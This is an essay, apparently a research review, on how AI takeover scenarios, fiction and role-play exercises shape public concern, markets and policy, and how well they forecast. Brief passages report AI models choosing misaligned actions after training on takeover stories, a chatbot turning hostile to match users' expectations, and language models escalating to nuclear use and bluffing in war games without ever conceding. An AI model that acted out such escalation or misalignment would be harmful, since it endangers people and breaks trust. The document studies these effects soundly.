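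Stories can also help people imagine what an event would be like for them, which a date alone does not. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had an AI system help people write stories about their own lives after a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. In two preregistered experiments, with 1,007 and 894 participants, writing a story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's story on the same issue did. The differences were 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 64th percentile. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding.

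This is the best evidence here on how a tabletop exercise might affect its players, who also help write the story they are in, although neither subject is AI. It suggests that an exercise could make takeoff feel much closer to the players without changing what they want governments to do. The effects also tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject, and takeoff is unfamiliar to most people.

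Making a story about AI risk more vivid seems to raise readers' concern a little. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward and colleagues describe an experiment on 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia. Each participant read a short story about a present or near-term danger, such as deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Concern rose after every story, and it was 0.06 points higher on the study's scale after the single-victim versions than after the statistical ones. Differences in how vivid people found the stories accounted for about two-thirds of that gap.

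The most compelling story in the set, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one not taken from the news. Its subject may have mattered more than its being fictional, since the other stories had different subjects. Takeoff stories have trouble focusing on a single victim, because no one stands out in a catastrophe that kills everyone. When advocates tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and risks to jobs and children did best.

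The experiment closest to a takeoff story was also the smallest, with 42 participants, all from a LessWrong channel on the messaging app Telegram. About half of them first imagined being the US president on the day advisers report that a Chinese AI has begun to improve itself recursively. In the scenario, China plans to give this AI control of its military within weeks, and the advisers unanimously recommend an immediate strike. Of this group, 38% (about eight people) authorised the strike.

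Everyone then estimated the chances of four kinds of US-China cooperation in the next hundred years. Those who had read about the crisis gave estimates 5 to 9 percentage points higher on all four. Their average for a robust mutual pause in AI development was 19%, against 13% in the other group. The combined result was just significant (p = 0.04), but with so few people, a handful of unusual answers could have produced it. The participants were also LessWrong readers, who had probably thought about such crises before.

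### Before-and-after surveys and the influence of films

Other researchers have surveyed the same people before and after they read or heard something. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards they took a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The result was inconclusive for fear of losing control over AI, which is the subject of most takeover stories. This may be because the surveys before and after the reading asked different questions about that fear, which makes a real change harder to detect.

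Nate Soares, who wrote the Sable story with Yudkowsky, spoke about their book at Harvard in March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave in surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of them didn't change their answer. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

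This is weak evidence about the book and even weaker evidence about its story. About 180 people attended, but half of them are missing from the results, and all of them had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. There was no comparison group. The speaker and moderator co-wrote the paper, and the moderator raised counterarguments during the event, so nobody can separate the effect of the talk from that of the discussion. But the pattern among newcomers resembles what Ashkinaze and colleagues found with random assignment, which makes it more believable.

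Evidence about films and television is weaker still, because researchers have mostly asked people what they watch and what they think. In a University of Texas survey, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, people who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to imagine AIs as emotional partners or apocalyptic robots than as a threat to jobs or a tool of surveillance. The abstract gives the significance level as p < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05, since chance alone would produce a result below 0.5 about half the time.

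The Texas survey can't show that entertainment strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI, because people who already fear robots may find robot films more realistic. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* nevertheless cites it as evidence of that effect. Science fiction viewers also don't seem especially hostile to AI. In a 2020 survey of 1,900 Americans, described by the University of Delaware, 67% of frequent viewers favoured developing AI, compared with 55% of less frequent viewers.

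### Citrini's memo from 2028

Investors act on what they read within hours, but even then a story's influence is hard to trace, as a scenario from early 2026 shows. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday, 22 February. The firm's founder, James van Geelen, and the investor Alap Shah wrote it as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on an economic collapse. They describe it in the preface as "a scenario, not a prediction". It covers the economic effects of very capable AI agents, but not the step from there to superintelligence.

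Bianet's *Citrini’nin 2028 senaryosu* describes a crisis that begins with a boom. Companies replace office workers with AI, profits reach records, and in October 2026 the S&P 500 share index approaches 8,000. The workers who lost their jobs find worse-paid work or none, so they spend less. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and the AI that replaced these workers doesn't replace their spending. Companies whose sales are falling then protect their profits by buying more AI and cutting more staff, which reduces spending again. According to the memo, nothing naturally stops this loop.

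In the scenario, AI assistants always look for the cheapest option, so delivery apps, travel sites and other middlemen lose their fees. Loans that depended on software companies' revenue go bad, and the government loses income tax just as more people need its help. By June 2028, the S&P 500 has fallen 38% and unemployment is 10.2%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in Fortune.

The memo uses the phrase "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches households. This is a weak point in the story, because output mostly enters GDP when someone pays for it. If households buy less and GDP keeps growing, somebody else must be buying more. In the memo, companies put their record profits into AI infrastructure, and that spending is income for the people who build data centres and make chips. It would partly offset the fall in household spending, though it might not help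 unemployed workers such as lawyers.

On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell 1% and a fund of software companies fell 4.8%, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) reports that IBM lost 13% and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. Shah said the reaction was larger than he had expected. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

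Some commentators went further, and DePorre (2026) called the memo the primary reason for the selling. The best support for this is that shares fell in the kind of business the memo described. The memo had used the delivery company DoorDash as an example of a business that profits from friction, and DoorDash's shares fell 6.6%, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*. Visa and Mastercard, which also depend on fees, fell sharply too.

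But other events could also have contributed to the fall. The memo came out on a Sunday, so Monday was investors' first chance to react to everything that had happened over the weekend. TRT Haber also attributes the fall partly to uncertainty about American trade policy. Guilfoyle (2026), in *More Than Citrini, Beyond Cybersecurity and What to Do Now*, also examined Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had recently introduced a security version of it, which could have hurt the cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike and Zscaler even without the memo.

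Investors were already nervous before they read the memo. The software fund had lost about 35% since September, including Monday's drop. Fortune (2026) reports that an essay by the AI executive Matt Shumer comparing the moment to the weeks before the pandemic had drawn 85 million views earlier in February. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that so many investors were betting on AI that a credible alternative story was enough to make some of them take their profits.

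Event studies are more exact. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market and subtract that from its actual move. If DoorDash usually moved one for one with the S&P 500, about 5.6 of its 6.6 points need another explanation. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this method to other AI news from the same months and finds that investors seemed to distinguish between business models instead of selling everything exposed to AI. Someone could do the same for Citrini by comparing the companies it named with similar ones it didn't.

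Until then, it is reasonable to think the memo deepened the losses of the payment and delivery companies whose business it attacked. No one knows how much it contributed to IBM's fall or the market's. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #157* later that week that most stocks seemed to have recovered, except those of the credit card companies. That fits with the memo having hurt those companies, since its argument about fees was one of its most specific claims.

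The memo also got a quick political response. A White House economist, trying to calm people down, called it science fiction, according to Kikar HaShabbat's *הדו"ח הוויראלי גרם טלטלה*.

### AI 2027 in Washington

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read AI 2027. He mentioned it in May 2025, the month after it came out, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. When Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

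AI 2027 had therefore reached Vance, who could act on it, but it is hard to point to anything he did as a result. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not want this, but their scenario is very unlikely to have caused it. Vance had already argued for fast development and against too much worry about safety in a Paris speech that February, two months before the scenario appeared.

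Vance's answer to Douthat shows how a reader can accept one part of a scenario and discount another. AI 2027 says China is close behind and that racing could kill everyone. Someone who already thought of AI as a race could find the first claim familiar and treat the second as a remote possibility. The interview doesn't show whether the scenario changed Vance's mind about either.

Congressional staff have played the AI Futures exercise, which may have influenced them more than reading did, but nobody has published a survey of their views before and after. In an April 2026 column, Axios grouped AI 2027 with Shumer's essay and Citrini's memo as modern science fiction that had driven a great deal of discussion. A policy adopted because of AI 2027 would be much stronger evidence of influence than discussion is, but the public record contains no clear example.

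### Could a story about a race start one?

One objection to scenarios like AI 2027 is that they may help bring about what they warn against. If American leaders read that China will race no matter what the United States does, they may decide to race first. Chinese leaders can read the same story and then see the Americans doing what it described.

The made-up scores used earlier to illustrate Intelligence Rising show when this could happen. In the version where racing endangers everyone, a team gets 5 points if both sides hold back, −10 if it holds back alone, 0 if it races alone and −6 if both race. Let p be the probability the team assigns to its rival holding back.

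- If it holds back, it can expect 5p − 10(1 − p) = 15p − 10 points.
- If it races, it can expect 0p − 6(1 − p) = 6p − 6 points.

Holding back is better when 15p − 10 is greater than 6p − 6, or when p is above 4/9 (about 44%). A government that puts p at 50% should hold back. If a story persuades it that p is only 40%, it should race, even though nothing about its rival has changed. A story would have to be far more persuasive to make a government that starts at 80% race.

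A ten-point shift is not much larger than the shifts in the Harvard survey and the LessWrong pilot, although neither involved a head of government. In the pilot, the shift went the other way. People who had just imagined a terrifying race thought cooperation was more likely, perhaps because imagining the crisis helped them see why both countries would want to cooperate.

A story can also change what leaders think is at stake. A leader who thinks only winning counts will race, but may consider holding back if AI 2027 convinces them that a race could end in everyone's death. The same scenario also makes the rival look less likely to stop, which encourages racing. Which effect is larger probably depends on what the reader believed before, and none of these experiments measured this in people who make such decisions.

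Defenders of alarming scenarios can reply that a warning may also prove wrong because it leads people to prevent the disaster it describes. This could happen with Citrini's memo. The economist Claudia Sahm objected that a crisis like the one it describes would bring extensive government intervention, not a spontaneous collapse. Shah himself suggested taxing windfall profits from AI to reduce the harm. If Congress did that and unemployment stayed low in 2028, the response of the memo's readers would be part of the reason.

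An author whose disaster never happens can always say that the warning prevented it. To take that claim seriously, we should want evidence that people who cited the warning at the time made a specific decision that blocked a specific step in the story. An author could also say beforehand which decisions would make the disaster less likely. AI 2027 partly does this with its slowdown ending, which depends on one committee's vote to stop using Agent-4.

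Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of text, including science fiction and essays about AI takeover, so these stories may also affect how the systems behave. In early 2026 Cameron Tice and colleagues tested this by training language models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about how AIs behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, and extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models helpful and safe weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The models were small by current standards and the added documents were synthetic, so the experiment doesn't show how much *A Fire Upon the Deep* or AI 2027 has affected any real system. Users' expectations can also affect how a model behaves. Scientific American describes research from the MIT Media Lab in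 which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange, and the chatbot then behaved as they had expected.

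## How far detailed scenarios and role-play predict what happens

A story can change what people expect without making their expectations more accurate. Nobody can yet check how well scenarios and exercises forecast an AI takeoff, but researchers have tested similar methods on elections, diplomatic crises and pay disputes. They found that detailed scenarios were a poor way to estimate probabilities and that role-play forecast well, though under conditions that a takeoff exercise mostly can't reproduce.

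### Why added detail persuades

Under the conjunction rule of probability, the chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance of either one alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). The rule holds whether or not the two are connected, because A happens whenever A and B both happen.

People often judge a detailed description more probable than a simpler one, even though adding a detail can't make a description more probable. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken and cares deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. When another group had to pick which description to bet $10 on, 56% still chose the feminist bank teller. Even among graduate students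 who had taken several statistics courses, 36% rated the longer description as more probable.

Professional forecasters can make the Linda mistake in their own field. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

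The invasion made the suspension seem more likely because it supplied a cause, and a motive has the same effect. In another experiment, students ranked by likelihood what the police might find out about a businessman under investigation. When one possibility was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When the description included a motive, that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did, even though the longer version rules out every other motive.

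DeWeerd advises scenario writers to avoid unexplained leaps, which amounts to telling them to supply a cause for everything. A well-made scenario is therefore more likely than a clumsy one to mislead readers about probability.

The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation, though. The two estimates came from different people, so no single forecaster contradicted themselves. Those asked only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, in which case the scenario gave the other group useful information and the 0.14% estimate was too low. Similarly, if a reader becomes more worried after AI 2027, their higher estimate alone doesn't show whether they were persuaded by a good story or learned about a route they had missed.

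Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main tool for estimating probabilities, and conjunctions are only part of the reason. Scenarios also favour outcomes that come about through one series of likely steps over outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. For example, it is easier to tell a story about a plan succeeding than to cover all the ways it could fail. An intelligence explosion is similarly easy to narrate as a series of steps. AI progress could stall because of a chip shortage, a string of failed training runs or something nobody has thought of, and few people would want to read a separate scenario for each possibility.

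### What imagining the future does to forecasts

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then thought he was more likely to win than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but imagining it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

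Some of Carroll's students also had to explain why the imagined event had happened, and their forecasts were no different from those of students who had only imagined it. So a scenario may change readers' expectations mainly because they have pictured the outcome, and less because of the reasons it gives. Carroll's explanation is that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily it comes to mind.

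These participants were students who each imagined one outcome. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave experts the kind of full scenario exercise that consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence. According to a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan at Econlib (2006), the experts thought through many possible futures for Canada, which might have broken up, and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards they judged every outcome more likely, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

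Dividing every estimate by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, turning a 40% estimate into 25%. But the exercise had also led the experts to raise their probabilities for things that didn't happen, and dividing doesn't fix that. The most affected were specialists who were also foxes, Tetlock's name for open-minded forecasters who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, but here the hedgehogs were protected by their refusal to take odd possibilities seriously. Open-minded specialists are also the kind of people one would want in a takeoff exercise.

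I don't think this shows that imagining change always makes forecasts worse. Canada stayed together, so anything that made experts rate its break-up as more likely was bound to hurt their accuracy, but the same exercise might have improved it if Quebec had left. The impossible total is the stronger result, because it was a mistake whatever happened to Canada.

People may also be able to learn to avoid this mistake. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of scenario training. It taught them to consider more possible futures and use decision trees, and warned them against predicting too much change and against probabilities that add up to more than 100%.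 Over the first year, these forecasters were more accurate than those with no training. A third group, who learned to start from how often similar events had happened and to average several estimates, did better still.

The scenario training combined imagining futures with warnings, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the benefit. The questions also stayed open for about a hundred days on average, much less time than most takeoff scenarios cover.

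### When "too many steps" is a good objection

Yudkowsky used the Istanbul experiment to criticise futurists long before he co-wrote a takeover story. In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. Critics of takeoff scenarios similarly object that the story needs too many things to go a certain way.

If a story has ten independent steps that are each 90% likely, as in the earlier example, the whole story has about a 35% chance of happening. If each step is only 64% likely, the chance falls to 0.64¹⁰, or about 1%, and the critic seems to be right.

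But the steps of a takeoff story may all depend on one thing, such as whether AI can learn to judge which research is worth doing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it can, and that each step is 98% likely if it can and 30% likely if it can't. Suppose also that the steps are otherwise independent.

1. Taken alone, each step has a probability of 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.64.
2. If the common cause is present, all ten steps happen with a probability of 0.98¹⁰, about 0.82.
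3. If it is absent, they all happen with a probability of 0.30¹⁰, about six in a million.
4. The whole story therefore has a probability of about 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%.

Each step still looks 64% likely, but the whole story is 41% likely, about 35 times the probability the critic calculated. The conjunction rule still holds, since the story is less likely than any single step.

The critic's mistake was to multiply the probabilities of each step on its own. Multiplication always works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In this example, those probabilities rise from 64% to 82%, 92% and 96%, and then approach 98%, because every step that happens is evidence for the common cause. After three steps, the common cause is about 97% likely. If the first step fails, the probability of the common cause drops to about 3%. A story like this is improbable at the start, but the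 rest becomes likely once the early steps happen, so it is worth checking whether they have.

The objection is therefore weak against the technical core of AI 2027. A superhuman coder, a superhuman researcher and rapid improvement in algorithms largely depend on the same facts about AI, so they would probably arrive together or not at all. The objection is much stronger against events with their own causes, such as China's theft of a model and the committee's vote to keep using Agent-4, which don't follow from AI being good at research. If six of the ten steps share the common cause and the other four are independent, each still 64% likely, the whole scenario has about a 7% chance of happening.

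Exact dates have the same problem. Assigning a month to every step adds a way to be wrong at each one, even if the order of events is right. Few people would defend every month in such a schedule, so attacking the whole schedule at once doesn't refute much.

The objection also doesn't show that a takeoff is unlikely, because a takeoff could happen in some other way. Twenty stories with a 2% chance each would add up to 40% if no two could both come true. People who defend takeover stories often argue like this, but the probabilities Tetlock's experts gave to separate stories added up to 158%. Someone who estimates the chance of a takeoff by listing routes to it will probably overestimate it.

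Arguments about a particular scenario are more productive if both sides say what common cause they think links the steps. A writer who can't name one has to accept a probability close to the product of the steps' separate probabilities. Once the writer names one, the question becomes how likely that cause is. If AI has only a 10% chance of learning research judgement, the probability of the ten-step story falls from 41% to about 8%, however well the steps fit together.

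### Role-play on real conflicts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green (2002) describes a role-play at the power company Contact Energy after New Zealand's government split up its electricity generator. Contact's executives played the managers of rival generating companies. In their roles, they behaved so differently from how they thought the market would work that the company ignored the result. A manager later said the exercise had "already foretold the future", and the company suffered for ignoring it. Green then describes a proper test.

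Green used six real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' strike, a pay dispute in American football and an investment decision at British Steel. Some participants read a description of a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list, as did game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. Other participants, mostly students, each received one role, met in character and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time. A role-play counted as correct if the group's decision matched the real one.

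Three years later, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists seemed to prefer. One was a 1975 dispute over water from the Euphrates that had brought Iraq and Syria close to war. The paper also dropped a case about a drug company's board because nobody had played the other side.

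| Method | Correct in 2002, six conflicts | Correct in 2005, eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27% | 28% |
| Reading and judging | 28% | 31% |
| Game theorists | 37% | 31% |
| Role-play | 64% | 62% |

Role-play produced more accurate forecasts than the game theorists did in all eight conflicts. When Green asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate each would be, their median answers were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

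In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested whether thinking about each side's point of view predicts decisions in a conflict as well as role-play does. Across nine conflicts, they asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 undergraduates to consider how each party would see the situation before predicting its decision. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time.

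Someone who writes a scenario alone and asks what Beijing would do next is thinking about roles, which on this evidence is barely more accurate than guessing. One likely reason is that each party reacts to what the others do, and a single person can't easily surprise themselves. The evidence also supports the AI Futures Project's practice of running exercises while it writes.

Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested structured analogies, in which forecasters systematically compare a conflict with similar ones from the past. These forecasts were right 45% of the time, which makes the method a decent substitute when nobody can organise a role-play. But it requires reasonably similar past cases, which don't exist for AI takeoff.

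The role-play results have some weaknesses. They cover only eight conflicts, which Green acknowledges is a small number, and for most of them the list of possible decisions was compiled after the conflict had ended. Someone who knows the outcome may unintentionally write the other options differently. For three conflicts, most of the independent raters thought that no option fully matched what happened. The game theorists were volunteers, 21 of the 558 whom Green first contacted, and there is no sign that they built formal models, so the experiments are better evidence about game theorists than about game theory. Still, I find it hard to explain away a 30-percentage-point gap across conflicts as different as a nurses' strike and a near-war.

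### Why takeoff is harder to role-play

Green could score the role-plays because each conflict led to one known decision, and the players chose from a short list. Green also excluded the answers of people who recognized the real conflict. In a takeoff game, players can do whatever they like, and there is no real takeoff to compare the result with.

A takeoff game also involves many decisions in sequence. If role-play gets each decision right 62% of the time and the ending depends on five of them, a game gets all five right only about 9% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent. They may not be, for the reasons that applied to the ten-step story, but one early mistake can also lead the rest of the game into situations that would never arise in the real world.

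Green used many separate groups for each conflict, and the most common result among many groups can be much more accurate than a single group's. If each group has a 60% chance of reaching the real decision and a 20% chance of reaching each of two others, the most common result among ten groups will be the real one about 86% of the time. In Green's study, the most common result was right in seven of the eight conflicts.

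Repeating a takeoff game provides less information than running independent games would, because the same people usually write the rules and decide the effects of players' moves. If the results of any two games have a correlation of ρ, n games provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent games. The 43 published games of Intelligence Rising all had the same three facilitators. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 would make them equivalent to fewer than five independent games.

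Role-play can predict decisions even when the players have no experience in the roles, at least in ordinary conflicts. Green's students weren't nurses or steel executives, but their groups reached the real decision 82% of the time in the nurses' dispute and 59% in the steel dispute. Green also ran the nurses' dispute with two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators and mediators. Neither group had reached an agreement after an hour and a half, but both then correctly predicted what the agreement would be.

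Role-play probably works partly because people bring ordinary human reactions to their roles. Students know what it is like to want more money or to resent a boss, but nobody knows what it is like to run a country while an AI improves itself every few weeks. A real president would also have advisers, secret intelligence and a career at stake. So there is some reason to trust role-play on whether two governments would quarrel over a treaty, but much less on anything that depends on what the AI does.

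Part of this can be tested now. Green called for more experiments on unresolved conflicts, and many of those involve AI. Several groups could role-play an ongoing negotiation between an AI company and a government, with the possible outcomes written down first. If the players usually predicted such decisions correctly, their behaviour in takeoff games would deserve more trust. I haven't seen any reports of this being done.

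### AI models as players

AI models don't get tired, so researchers could run thousands of games with them. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tried this on a small scale with 21 nuclear crisis games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves.

On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the opponent would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announcement, so the models could bluff. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were adapted from Herman Kahn's ladder of escalation. The games lasted 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as many as in the recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisers during the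 Cuban Missile Crisis.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender. No model ever chose one, though losing models sometimes became less violent. The Cuban Missile Crisis, by contrast, ended with concessions from both sides.

Deadlines seemed to strongly affect which model won. In games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. Claude won all six without a deadline and only two of six with one. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may have contributed. If the effect is real, a designer influences the result by telling AI players that the game ends on turn 15.

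Another rule of the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of this rule, although it had already chosen extreme actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

So AI players solve the problem of small samples only in a narrow sense. Payne's models made about 650 choices without a concession, which is good evidence about those three models in that game. Running the game another thousand times would measure their behavior more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether a human leader would back down. The models also differed so much that the result depends on which ones a researcher picks, so any broader conclusion rests on a sample of three.

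We also have some direct evidence that the models don't behave like people. Payne cites a 2024 study in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was worded, and failed to represent meaningful differences between opponents. Newer models may behave differently, but someone would have to test them. A takeoff game whose players never make concessions would probably end in a race every time, and running more games would only make that result look more solid.

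Payne thinks simulations with AI are useful if researchers calibrate them against what we know of human reasoning. Green's conflicts seem an obvious place to start, since we know both the real decisions and how often human players reached them. But a language model's training data may include accounts of the real dispute, or even Green's papers, so the model could repeat the known decision instead of predicting it. Using conflicts that are still unresolved avoids this problem.

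I think AI players are most useful for testing how a rule changes a game. A designer could run the same game 500 times with a deadline and 500 times without one, then check whether only the biggest differences also appear with human players. A model could also play the AI, but its portrayal of a much more capable system may draw on takeover stories in its training data, which are the same fictional evidence Yudkowsky warned people about.

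### Making scenarios easier to test

A writer can keep the story and attach separate claims to it, each with a date and a probability that assumes the earlier claims came true. For example, there might be a 60% chance that AI does most of the research at some company by the end of 2027. If so, there might be a 50% chance that the company's progress at least doubles in the following year and, if both happen, a 70% chance that a rival stays within three months of it. The whole sequence then has a 21% chance of happening. A critic can dispute one number without rejecting the story, and if the first claim fails, the other two don't count.

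People make far fewer conjunction errors when they think in whole numbers of cases than in percentages. A writer could therefore imagine 100 worlds that all look like the present one, ask in how many of them the company automates its research, and then ask in how many of those a rival keeps up. This makes it harder to give the second question a higher number than the first, because the second group of worlds is part of the first.

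Some of the claims should also be conditional on policy decisions. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting what would happen under different policies, which could mean estimating the probability of an outcome with a pause and without one. They also want officials to agree on triggers for rethinking their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or doing more than half of all AI research. A trigger is useful only if people can agree on whether it has happened, and there is no accepted way to measure how much AI research is done by AI.

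Several contrasting scenarios are better than one if their probabilities have to add up to 100%. Tetlock's experts would have noticed their mistake if someone had made them add up their answers for Canada. The set should include a dull future and an entry for anything the writers haven't thought of. The writers should also describe each scenario in similar detail, because a stall that gets one page will seem less likely than a takeoff that gets fifty.

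Exercises need rules fixed in advance more than written scenarios do. Before the first game, organisers should publish how many games they will run, how they will decide the results of common moves, and what will count as a race or a broken treaty. They should also write down what they expect to happen. If the players then do something else, the organisers learn something, and outsiders can see that the organisers didn't just find what they were looking for.

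Someone then has to publish the scores, including the bad ones. The AI Futures Project deserves credit for grading AI 2027, but it graded its own work. Sarma and colleagues argue that whoever checks influential forecasts should be independent of the organisations whose futures the forecasts predict. It would also help if scenario writers named the scorer before anyone knew the results.

How a scenario should be scored depends on its purpose. In a reply to critics of forecasting tournaments, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) distinguish two aims. The tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts judge probabilities better, with few false alarms, and needed questions that would resolve quickly. The critics wanted warnings of rare disasters, even if that meant many false alarms. A takeoff scenario may be a warning of this kind, in which case one false alarm shouldn't discredit it. But its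 writers should say beforehand how many false alarms they would accept, since otherwise no outcome could count against them.

Some forecasts can't be fully judged for decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions about national borders and nuclear weapons that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some of which could not be fully settled until 2022. Those subjects change slowly and, unlike AI takeoff, have plenty of history behind them.

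Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought stake their reputations on negotiated bets about the questions that divide them, and keep score publicly. Suppose people who expect a fast takeoff give an 80% chance that AI will choose most of a leading company's research directions by the end of 2028, and sceptics give 20%. If it happens, an observer who had trusted both sides equally should now put 80% on the first group being right, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. If it doesn't, the observer should put 80% on the sceptics. It is hard to find an event that the two sides really disagree about and that will be settled before a takeoff would make the bet pointless.
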